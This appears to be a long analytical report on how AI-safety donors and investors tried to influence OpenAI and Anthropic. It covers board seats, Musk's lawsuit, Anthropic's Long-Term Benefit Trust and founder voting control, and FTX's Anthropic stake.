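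Rosie Campbell, who had worked on one of OpenAI's long-term safety teams, signed the letter calling for Altman's return. According to a press report of her testimony, reposted by SarkariForms, she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She saw Altman's return as the safest option left once the board had acted, so signing the letter did not always mean rejecting the directors' concerns.

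DeepMind's founders could hold Google to its promises only by threatening to leave, so the threat protected the lab's safety terms. At OpenAI, the same kind of threat defeated the directors who were most worried about safety. A donor's vote has much effect only if the researchers would accept the result, or if the donor's director has secured enough support from them and the main investor beforehand.

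Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman is still in charge while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned about safety have gone. But he needs to compare this outcome with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. According to Loeber's reader, Altman had already been saying that Toner should leave the board for criticising OpenAI, so she might well have lost her seat anyway, more quietly.

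Open Philanthropy's other grants may have weakened Toner's position. She and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy mostly funded. Loeber thought it inappropriate for two of six directors to have such close ties to one group, because it cast doubt on whether they voted independently. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy had any part in the dismissal. But when one donor funds much of a small field, its allies look like a faction, which makes it harder for them to gain strangers' trust.

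### Benefits that supporters cannot disclose

Supporters of the grant have argued that the board seat did more good than outsiders can see. One wrote that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. Another recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the seat had led to positive changes at OpenAI, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them.

The secrecy is plausible, and the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that Karnofsky achieved nothing. But supporters would probably also claim hidden benefits if he had achieved little, because people who spend years trying to influence an organisation tend to believe that they succeeded. For example, a reader might start out thinking there was a 50% chance that the seat made a real difference. If supporters would claim hidden benefits 90% of the time when there were some, and 60% of the time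 when there were none, their claim should raise that estimate only to 60%. These figures are invented, but a claim that no one can check will rarely move an estimate much further than this, and a second-hand report of such a claim should move it less.

Open Philanthropy could have offered better evidence without revealing confidential information. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the 2017 explanation of the grant before publication, and they could have reviewed a follow-up in the same way. An outside reviewer could also have read the confidential material and published only a conclusion.

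Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considered the grant neither one of Open Philanthropy's better ones nor one of its worse ones. He thought there had been benefits in taking part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He had reason to defend a grant that put him on the board, so his lukewarm verdict deserves more weight than praise would. It is also consistent with Open Philanthropy's original reasoning that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, since most grants of that kind don't produce one.

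Some supporters pointed to a more concrete result, OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment research over the next four years. Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier, and no one has shown that his work led to the promise. The promise was also smaller than it sounded. If the computing power used in training grows about fourfold a year, as critics of the promise estimated, a fifth of the 2023 supply is less than a tenth of 1% of the 2027 supply. If the board seat did help build up safety research at OpenAI, much of that gain was lost when the company later closed both of its long-term safety teams. Campbell testified that about half of her team left OpenAI instead of taking other jobs there.

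### What Musk gave and what he got

Musk had also funded safety research through the Future of Life Institute. He was a founder of OpenAI and co-chaired its board with Altman, so his influence there did not come from his gifts alone. He gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and paid $12.7 million towards the rent on OpenAI's offices between 2016 and 2020. Fortune (2025) put his gifts at around $45 million, but the judge in his lawsuit treated $38 million as undisputed. Either sum was a small part of the $1 billion in commitments described in OpenAI's founding announcement. By 2020, donors had supplied about 13% of that $1 billion.

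When the founders began discussing a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted control of it. According to PBS, he testified that he first sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats, and expected new investors to dilute his share. The other founders refused. Altman testified that they felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would have funded it.

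That September Musk used the leverage every donor has and told his co-founders he would stop giving money until they made a firm commitment to remain a non-profit. Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in private notes that November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the charity from Musk and convert it without him.

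Musk's money had therefore given him no veto, though at least one co-founder felt strongly that he had a moral claim. He left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent, which came to just under $10 million more. A few weeks after he left, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw OpenAI's plans for a commercial venture and wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Musk was at least partly aware. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In his only known reply, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

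By then, another threat from Musk to withhold money would have made little difference, because Microsoft's first investment was 26 times as large as everything he had given OpenAI.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He mainly argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the charitable purpose he gave it for. He said he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a non-profit and share its technology openly.

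OpenAI replied that a donor in Musk's position could not enforce such a trust even if one existed. It argued that he had given his money for OpenAI's general purposes, and that such a gift creates no trust. Musk had also not paid OpenAI directly. His early gifts went through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax-exempt status. Later ones went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Donors to these charitable accounts give the money away but can still recommend which charities receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money when he paid it into the accounts and took the tax deduction.

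In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said it was a "toss-up" whether a trust existed and refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring, but she agreed that using the public's money to turn a charity into a business does serious harm, according to Local News Matters.

Her January 2026 ruling was better for donors. She concluded that a donor who creates a charitable trust can enforce it. The California Supreme Court had decided in 1964 that people with a special interest in a charitable trust, and not only the state's attorney general, can sue to enforce it. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. Musk's use of donor-advised funds did not change the conclusion, because the funds had made the gifts to OpenAI on his recommendation. Whether he had attached his two conditions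 was a question for the trial.

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He still sought the return of up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, and the break-up of the for-profit company (Michigan Public, 2026). The money would have gone to the charity, not to Musk, because such a claim is meant to restore what the charity has lost.

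On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach, so his claim was too late if that was before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the limits on profits. The jurors unanimously rejected this argument. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. Askhoma's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk's lawyer said that he planned to appeal.

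The verdict left the main questions open, because the jury never considered whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. The January ruling remains the most useful guidance for donors, but it is one trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts may disagree. A donor who wants to rely on the ruling should write the condition down when making the gift and act soon after the charity first departs from that condition. That is hard when a charity changes gradually, because each step can look too small to justify a lawsuit, and the time limit for suing may start running at the first step.

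Open Philanthropy would probably have had a weaker case than Musk. It gave its $30 million as general support and published no condition that OpenAI stay a non-profit. Its executive director was on OpenAI's board when the for-profit arm was announced in March 2019, so it could hardly have claimed that it learned of the change later. By the jury's reasoning, any claim about that change would have expired by March 2022.

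### Donors' rights and shareholders' rights

The table compares the usual position of a donor to an American charity with that of a shareholder in an American company. Either can negotiate for more.

| | Donor | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | None | A share of any dividends and sale proceeds |
| Choice of directors | None, unless the charity agrees to it | A vote, unless the shares carry none |
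| Information | Public filings and whatever the charity agrees to share | Financial reports and a limited right to inspect company records |
| Way out | Can stop giving but cannot recover past gifts | Can sell the shares if there is a buyer |
| Lawsuits | Usually has to prove that the gift carried a specific condition | Can sue over their own rights, or on the company's behalf if directors break their duties |
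| Public enforcement | State attorneys general supervise charities | Regulators enforce securities law, mainly to protect investors |

Musk also tried to use something close to a shareholder's rights. He and Zilis brought claims on OpenAI's behalf as "members" of the organisation, according to a May 2025 order in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Long before the trial, the judge dismissed the claims that Altman and Brockman had broken their duties to OpenAI.

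A shareholder has more rights than a donor, but most of those rights protect the value of an investment. A shareholder who thinks a company is reckless but very profitable will struggle to persuade a court that the directors have wronged its shareholders. A donor who attached a written condition to a gift could in principle enforce the mission itself. The strongest arrangement for a safety donor would therefore have been a gift paid in instalments under a contract, with lasting rights to appoint a director, to receive information and to be repaid if OpenAI gave up its charitable structure. OpenAI might have refused such terms, but donors had the best chance of getting them in 2016 and 2017, before it had investors.

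The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more legal power over OpenAI than any of its donors. They spent a year reviewing its plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 after making commitments to the attorneys general. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint all the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

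In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to that committee. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, and he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers when it made the 2017 grant. No donor is known to have paid for his place. He has a vote at the foundation but is only an observer on the company's board. In June, Fried had argued that the new structure constrains the directors no more than the old one did in 2023, and that Altman had selected the current board. Christiano's appointment adds an independent voice, but OpenAI's employees could still threaten to leave if the committee blocked a release they wanted.

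## What influence did safety-minded investors get at Anthropic?

Anthropic let safety donors buy a stake in a frontier lab from its first large funding round, which OpenAI, as a charity, could not do. At least four of the five investors that Anthropic named in its 2021 Series A, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, also funded AI safety work. Safety donors therefore probably had more weight among Anthropic's owners then than at any time since.

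### The rights that came with the Series A

The investors' contracts are private, but Anthropic's charter is on file with Delaware. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes a 2024 version in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. That version gave the Series A investors a say over changes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

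The charter allowed two routes for changing the Trust. The first required separate approval from the founders, the Series A investors and the holders of other voting preferred shares, so the Series A investors could block it however small their stake had become. If Tallinn had supplied more than half of the Series A round, as a lead investor may, and had kept his shares, he could have blocked this route by himself.

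Under the second route, holders of 75% of all the voting power could change the Trust without the separate consent of the Series A investors. The threshold rose to 85% in November 2025, so after that date the Series A investors and their allies would have needed more than 15% of the votes to block a change. Their veto also only let them block changes to the Trust. It did not let them tell Anthropic which models to train.

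The Series A contracts also contained the Trust's forerunner, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was due to choose its first director in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. This is the best evidence that the first round had a lasting effect on how the company is run, but it is much weaker evidence that the investors asked for the committee. Anthropic wrote that it had been developing the structure since the company was founded. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the Trust, also traces it to the founders' own commitments.

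Later investors with no record of funding AI safety bought far more of the company, knowing that the Trust would come to choose most of its directors. A defender of the donors could still argue that ordinary venture capitalists would have refused to give up control of the board in 2021, and may be right.

### Muehlhauser's seat

Luke Muehlhauser, Tallinn's choice of director, joined the board, though it is not public which shareholders elected him. His job at Open Philanthropy also gave him ties to Moskovitz. Like Tallinn at DeepMind, he owed his duties to the company, not to the people who wanted him there. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits, so he had more freedom to argue for caution than a director of an ordinary company.

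He had left by 2024, after about three years at most. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the Trust had not yet filled "Luke's seat". By then the Trust had chosen its first director, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps. Anthropic announced his appointment in May 2024, although it had expected the Trust to elect someone the previous autumn. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Neither man came from AI safety research, and there is no public evidence that Tallinn had a say in either choice.

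Profiles have also described Tallinn as an observer on Anthropic's board. It is unclear whether he still is one.

### How shareholders steer a company

Shareholders get most of their power from voting for directors. Anthropic pointed out in its explanation of the Trust that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

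Investors in start-ups may get board seats, vetoes over certain decisions (known as consent rights), and confidential information early enough to object before a decision is final. A company that will soon need more money also has a reason to listen to people who might supply it.

The table shows what the Series A investors had of each.

| Source of power | In the early years | After the listing in November 2026 |
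|---|---|---|
| Votes | Votes attached to their preferred shares | At most 49.9% for all ordinary shareholders together |
| Directors | Muehlhauser on the board | The Trust and the founders elect every director |
| Consent rights | A separate vote on one route to changing the Trust | No separate class of shares for Series A investors |
| Information | Contract terms undisclosed; Muehlhauser saw board papers | Public filings, which everyone can read |
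| Threat to withhold money | They supplied the first large round | Their $124 million was under 0.1% of the money Anthropic had raised |

The safety-minded investors lost their place on Anthropic's board before the company's listing. When Anthropic raised its Series C in 2023, it created a board seat to be elected by investors in that round and later ones, but gave earlier investors no equivalent. Popular AI reads Anthropic's filing for the listing as letting the Trust and the founders elect the whole board, which would leave no seat for any investors.

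The investors lost their financial leverage because later investments were so much larger. If Tallinn had threatened to put in no more money, it would have made little difference to Anthropic. By October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the Series A was about 0.09% of that. A single round in May 2026 brought in $65 billion, more than 500 times as much as the Series A. Amazon had committed up to $33 billion in total, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a firm that deals in private shares. Google bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

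The early investors' voting weight fell because Anthropic sold voting shares to others and then gave its founders a majority. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Those shares diluted the early investors' ownership but not their voting power.

Anthropic depends so heavily on its big suppliers, however, that it has to take their wishes seriously whether or not they can vote. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing.

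### How seven founders got 50.1% of the votes

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven founders lasting control. *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’: Anthropic founders seek control* (Dina, 2026) reports that each founder owned about 2% of the company, or about 14% together. Figures in the October filing imply smaller stakes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder had about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company, which would mean each founder owned about 1.4% and all seven owned about 10%.

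The founders got their majority through a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns it 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Class A shares, which the public can buy, have the other 49.9%. This split stays the same however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

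An investor who owned 1% of the Class A shares would therefore have about 0.5% of the general vote, and would lose to the founders even with the support of every other outside shareholder. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The October filing was preliminary, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports the same 50.1% for the founders in the completed listing.

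Outside votes could still matter in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. An early investor might therefore influence a decision that divided the founders, if the other Class A holders agreed.

The vote to approve this arrangement was probably the last in which the early investors' shares could have had much effect. How Tallinn, Moskovitz and the others voted is not public. A safety-minded investor could have had good reasons to agree, since founder control also stops a less careful buyer from taking over. But anyone who had bought shares mainly to vote for safety would have given up most of that power by agreeing.

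### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust is the main check on the founders. It has five trustees, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. A special class of stock, Class T, lets them elect and remove certain directors. The Trust could at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three. It was due to gain the third seat eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, or by May 2027 at the latest. AI Lab Watch calculated that this would happen in November 2024.

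Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have elected their successors since then. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the chief executive and directors about new appointments. They can ask the company for any information reasonably relevant to the Trust's purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some, for example to protect its customers' secrets. Anthropic must also notify them before certain major actions. The 2024 charter required five days' notice before a transfer of shares with half or more of the voting power.

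These powers are indirect, because trustees do not approve models or set the company's strategy. If they thought a planned model was too dangerous, they could advise against it and replace directors who ignored the danger. The new directors could then replace the chief executive, but as at OpenAI, this would work only if the staff accepted it.

How the Trust uses its powers depends on who the trustees are. The first five included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano the following April, and the Trust was slow to replace them. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the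 Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems a fair description of the trustees' careers, though an experienced outsider may be more willing to confront a chief executive than a specialist who knows everyone at the company.

Two of the first trustees had ties to the safety donors' circle through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible. Zach Robinson led one of its main organisations, and Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Such ties do not amount to investor control, since the investors had no publicly known right to name a trustee. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that its members would not answer to people who profit from the company.

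### Can investors overrule the Trust?

Critics suspected from the start that shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large that majority had to be. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who feared losing their positions would avoid upsetting them. It also suggested that Amazon and Google might be able to reach the required majority.

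The charter addressed part of this criticism. It excluded non-voting preferred shares from the count and required approval from 75% of the directors, which meant at least four on a board of five. Once the Trust had chosen three of the five, shareholders could not amend this part of the charter without the support of at least two of the Trust's picks. But the agreement that governs the Trust was still secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it offered an easier way around these requirements. Anthropic's critics also worried about a clause that lets some long-term shareholders enforce that agreement in court. One critic later reported hearing from an independent person that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if a trust breaks its own rules.

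Some legal scholars think investors should be able to remove such guardians. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School base their case on the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, as Gioino recounts. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the firm that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value, and the next year it overrode the directors and gave the Israeli firm permanent rights.

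Fried argued in June 2026 that Anthropic had avoided this danger because a supermajority of its investors could end the Trust. He called this power a kill switch and expected it to make the trustees back off before they went too far. His reasoning is persuasive for ordinary business disputes, but less reassuring for a safety donor, because investors would want to remove trustees who delayed a dangerous but very profitable model.

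The listing changed who holds this power. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees have their own Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters. Ordinary investors cannot overrule the Trust on their own, so it is safer from them than Fried's account suggests. But the Series A investors have presumably lost the separate class vote that let them help protect the Trust, because it came with their preferred shares and all five classes in the new structure are common stock.

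### When shareholders' votes change what a firm does

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared "exit", such as selling shares in a harmful firm, with "voice", or voting to change its conduct. In their model, majority voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people and have spread their money widely.

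A simplified version of the reasoning shows why a little concern can be enough. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a company c in profit and spare the public harm worth h. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the company loses sc, while the other shareholders lose (1 − s)c. If the shareholder gives other people's welfare a weight of λ relative to their own, they vote for the delay when

λ[h − (1 − s)c] > sc.

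Suppose a delay would cost a company $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm, and a shareholder values each dollar of benefit to others at one cent. With 0.1% of the company, this shareholder would lose $1 million but value the net benefit to others at about $20 million, so they would vote for the delay. With 10%, they would lose $100 million and value the net benefit to others at $21 million, so they would vote against it. People with small stakes can therefore vote by their conscience with little to lose, but someone with a large part of their fortune in one company would need to care much more about others to vote the same way.

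The result depends on shareholders being able to decide whether to train or release an AI model, and at Anthropic they cannot. The company does not put these decisions to a shareholder vote, and the founders' share would determine the outcome if it did. The theoretical model is therefore most useful for thinking about the founders. Their stakes are large enough to give them a reason to favour profit, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally lose by choosing caution.

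Hart and Zingales argued earlier that shareholders act on their principles only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how this can lead a principled company to lose its principles. A bidder might offer a high price, planning to raise profits by dropping those principles. Each small shareholder reasons that their own shares will not decide the takeover, so they sell, and the bidder wins even if most of them dislike the plan. Managers who fear such a bid may abandon the principles before one is made.

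Hart and Zingales suggested defending against hostile takeovers with unequal voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic has adopted versions of both. The founders' majority makes a hostile takeover practically impossible, which protects the company's mission from shareholders who are indifferent to it but also lets the company ignore those who are concerned about it.

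According to the Harvard chapter, this probably won't be enough, because the strongest pressure will probably come from employees who own shares and technology companies that supply computing power. Both gain from faster growth, and a frontier lab cannot do without either. Sam Altman's dismissal and return at OpenAI support this view, since staff and Microsoft defeated a board that shareholders could not remove. Anthropic's employees also have a formal role in overruling the Trust. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, which may make them better guardians than OpenAI's staff were, but their wealth now depends on the share price.

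### Did the investors change what Anthropic did?

Founders may listen to investors who cannot outvote them, so formal rights are only part of an investor's influence. Strong evidence of such informal influence would be a director's account of a particular decision, or a sacrifice that investors had wanted the company to make and the founders had at first resisted. No such evidence is public, so the best test is to compare what the investors are known to have wanted with what Anthropic did.

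The 2023 pause letter is the clearest test of these investors' influence. Tallinn's institute organised it, and Muehlhauser was probably still on Anthropic's board. Safety-minded investors have rarely had better access to a frontier lab. Anthropic still declined to sign, and told Semafor only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. Declining to sign a letter is less serious than refusing to slow down, but Anthropic did not announce a pause either, so if Tallinn pressed for one in private, he failed.

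Some investors may have expected more restraint. According to an account that has circulated among AI safety researchers, Anthropic told early investors it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Whether anyone made such a promise is disputed, and no public contract contains it. Anthropic's public statements were more limited. When it announced the Series A in 2021, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would "concentrate on research in the immediate term". An investor could have taken that as a sign of restraint, but it left Anthropic free to build products later.

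By 2023 Anthropic was publicly arguing for the opposite of such a promise. It wrote that effective safety research depended on building frontier models, and its outside lawyers said it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in its 2026 filing that it planned to use AI to build better AI, and warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed. If early investors received a private assurance, it did not bind the company. Like Musk at OpenAI, they would have needed a written condition and a right to enforce it.

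Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better candidate for investor influence. The company published it in September 2023 to link the training and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. The first version, as quoted in the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic employees told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

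No public record shows Muehlhauser or any investor proposing the policy or improving its terms. Muehlhauser was probably still a director when Anthropic adopted it, and it matched the concerns that had led Tallinn to want him on the board. But Christiano's research group had helped develop the idea of such policies, and Anthropic's founders had their own interest in it. The donors may have done more to bring the policy about by funding the field that developed the idea than by owning shares.

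The pause in that policy was weaker than many people had thought, because the rules implied it but Anthropic had not separately promised to stop. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. The early investors did not prevent this change. Muehlhauser had left by then, and the Series A investors' consent right covered the Trust, not the scaling policy.

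Amodei moved closer to Tallinn's position later that year. He called for a slowdown in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws requiring outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic would let evaluators work inside the company even if other labs did not, but would accept other limits only if they applied to the whole industry.

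Tallinn had been asking for a pause for more than three years by then, so he may have helped to make the idea respectable. There is no evidence that his shares had anything to do with it. Calling for limits on every lab also disadvantages Anthropic less than stopping alone would, and some critics dismiss such calls as a way for the largest developers to protect their lead. If Anthropic unilaterally delayed a profitable model at an investor's request, that would be much better evidence of influence.

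### Tallinn's verdict on his own strategy

Tallinn called the strategy a failure long before Anthropic's founders secured their voting majority. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor in April 2023. He complained that people worried about AI in private but were reluctant to do anything about it in public. If he was right, the labs' leaders understood his concerns and shared many of them, but competition still gave each lab a reason to continue. A larger stake or another seat on Anthropic's board would not have removed that competition.

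He therefore looked to governments, and in 2023 he thought their best option was to cap the computing power anyone could use to train a new model. Such a cap might do less now than he hoped. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that most of its models that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, according to Dina, so a limit at that level would not have affected most of them. Kaplan also argued that a limit based only on how well a model predicts text could push labs towards methods that may be riskier.

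On the BBC that month, Tallinn called for a moratorium on training any new models, which would avoid the problem of choosing a number. He said no government had understood what was coming. He cited the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

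## What happened to FTX's stake in Anthropic?

The largest known investment by a safety donor in a frontier lab came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, four times the total of the Series A that Tallinn led. It was bankrupt thirteen months later, and by mid-2024 its administrators had agreed to sell all the shares to help repay the customers whose money FTX had used to buy them.

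### Bankman-Fried as a safety donor

Bankman-Fried studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then traded at Jane Street. He founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He was the most famous donor in effective altruism, and he said publicly that he had gone into cryptocurrency to make as much money as possible and give it away. Like many in the movement, he worried about AI, and he still does. In November 2026 he told a podcaster from prison that there was a 25% chance of AI destroying humanity (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*).

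He acted on this concern mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 as part of FTX's charitable foundation. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a former grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, ran it. By the end of June the fund had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million across all its causes, including AI safety and pandemic prevention.

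The fund's AI grantees included the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, and the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The fund was on course to become one of the largest funders of AI safety, a field that had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy.

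Alameda paid for the Anthropic shares several months before the Future Fund opened, and Bankman-Fried owned about 90% of Alameda. No charity had a claim on the stake, so any profit would have reached safety groups only if he had chosen to give it to them. He had promised to give away nearly all his wealth, but his grantees could not have enforced that promise.

### The payment and the date

Some accounts date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022. Alameda paid in October 2021, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026). That was about five months after Anthropic's Series A. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, also puts the investment in late 2021. But Anthropic did not announce its Series B until 29 April 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022).

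Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) reconciles the two dates by reporting that Alameda put up the money in October 2021 and that it became about 44.5 million preferred shares in the 2022 Series B. The earlier date matters more for judging the payment's effects because that is when the money became available to Anthropic.

The shares amounted to about 13.6% of Anthropic, implying a valuation of about $3.7 billion. The company had around 40 employees when it announced the round and had not yet released Claude. Anthropic said the money would help it build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of AI models that need a lot of computing power. The same infrastructure can also be used to make models more capable, though the description could have reassured an investor who cared about safety.

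Caroline Ellison, who helped run Alameda, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, put in some of the other $80 million, so FTX and people connected to Bankman-Fried together supplied more than the 86% of the round that came from FTX. How far FTX sped up Anthropic's work depends on whether the company could have raised the money elsewhere.

FTX's shares carried no votes. Mutual acquaintances had introduced Bankman-Fried to Amodei, and both men were concerned about powerful AI. But Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting shares. Although Bankman-Fried was the biggest investor in Anthropic's first two rounds, he therefore had less formal power than Series A investors who had paid far less. He could still have tried to persuade Amodei, but there is no public evidence that he changed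 any decision at the company.

Amodei's caution protected Anthropic. If the shares had carried votes in proportion to their number, FTX's bankruptcy would have given more than a tenth of the votes to administrators whose job was to raise cash. The episode is less encouraging for donors, because a founder who is free to choose investors can accept a safety donor's money without giving the donor any say, even when the donor is paying for most of the round.

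### Where the $500 million came from

FTX was supposed to hold the money and cryptocurrency that its customers deposited for trading. Instead, Bankman-Fried let Alameda take billions of dollars and spend them on risky trades, start-ups, property and political donations. Prosecutors found that the $500 million invested in Anthropic also came from FTX's customers, according to Huxiu.

In November 2022 a report about Alameda's finances alarmed customers, who rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them because about $8 billion was missing, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

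The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy filing, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other work because they expected the money. Open Philanthropy invited groups that had lost funding to apply to it, but paused most of its new commitments in the area while it decided how to spread its money over many more applicants.

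Groups that had already received their grants risked having to return them. American bankruptcy law lets administrators recover some payments that a company made in the two years before it failed, including payments, such as grants, that it made while insolvent without getting anything of similar value in return. In December 2022, FTX's new managers asked recipients to return their donations and warned that they might go to court to recover them.

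The Alignment Research Center said it would give back its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, which holds the failed company's assets. In 2023 FTX's lawyers asked the court to order the Center for AI Safety to hand over records about $6.5 million it had received in 2022.

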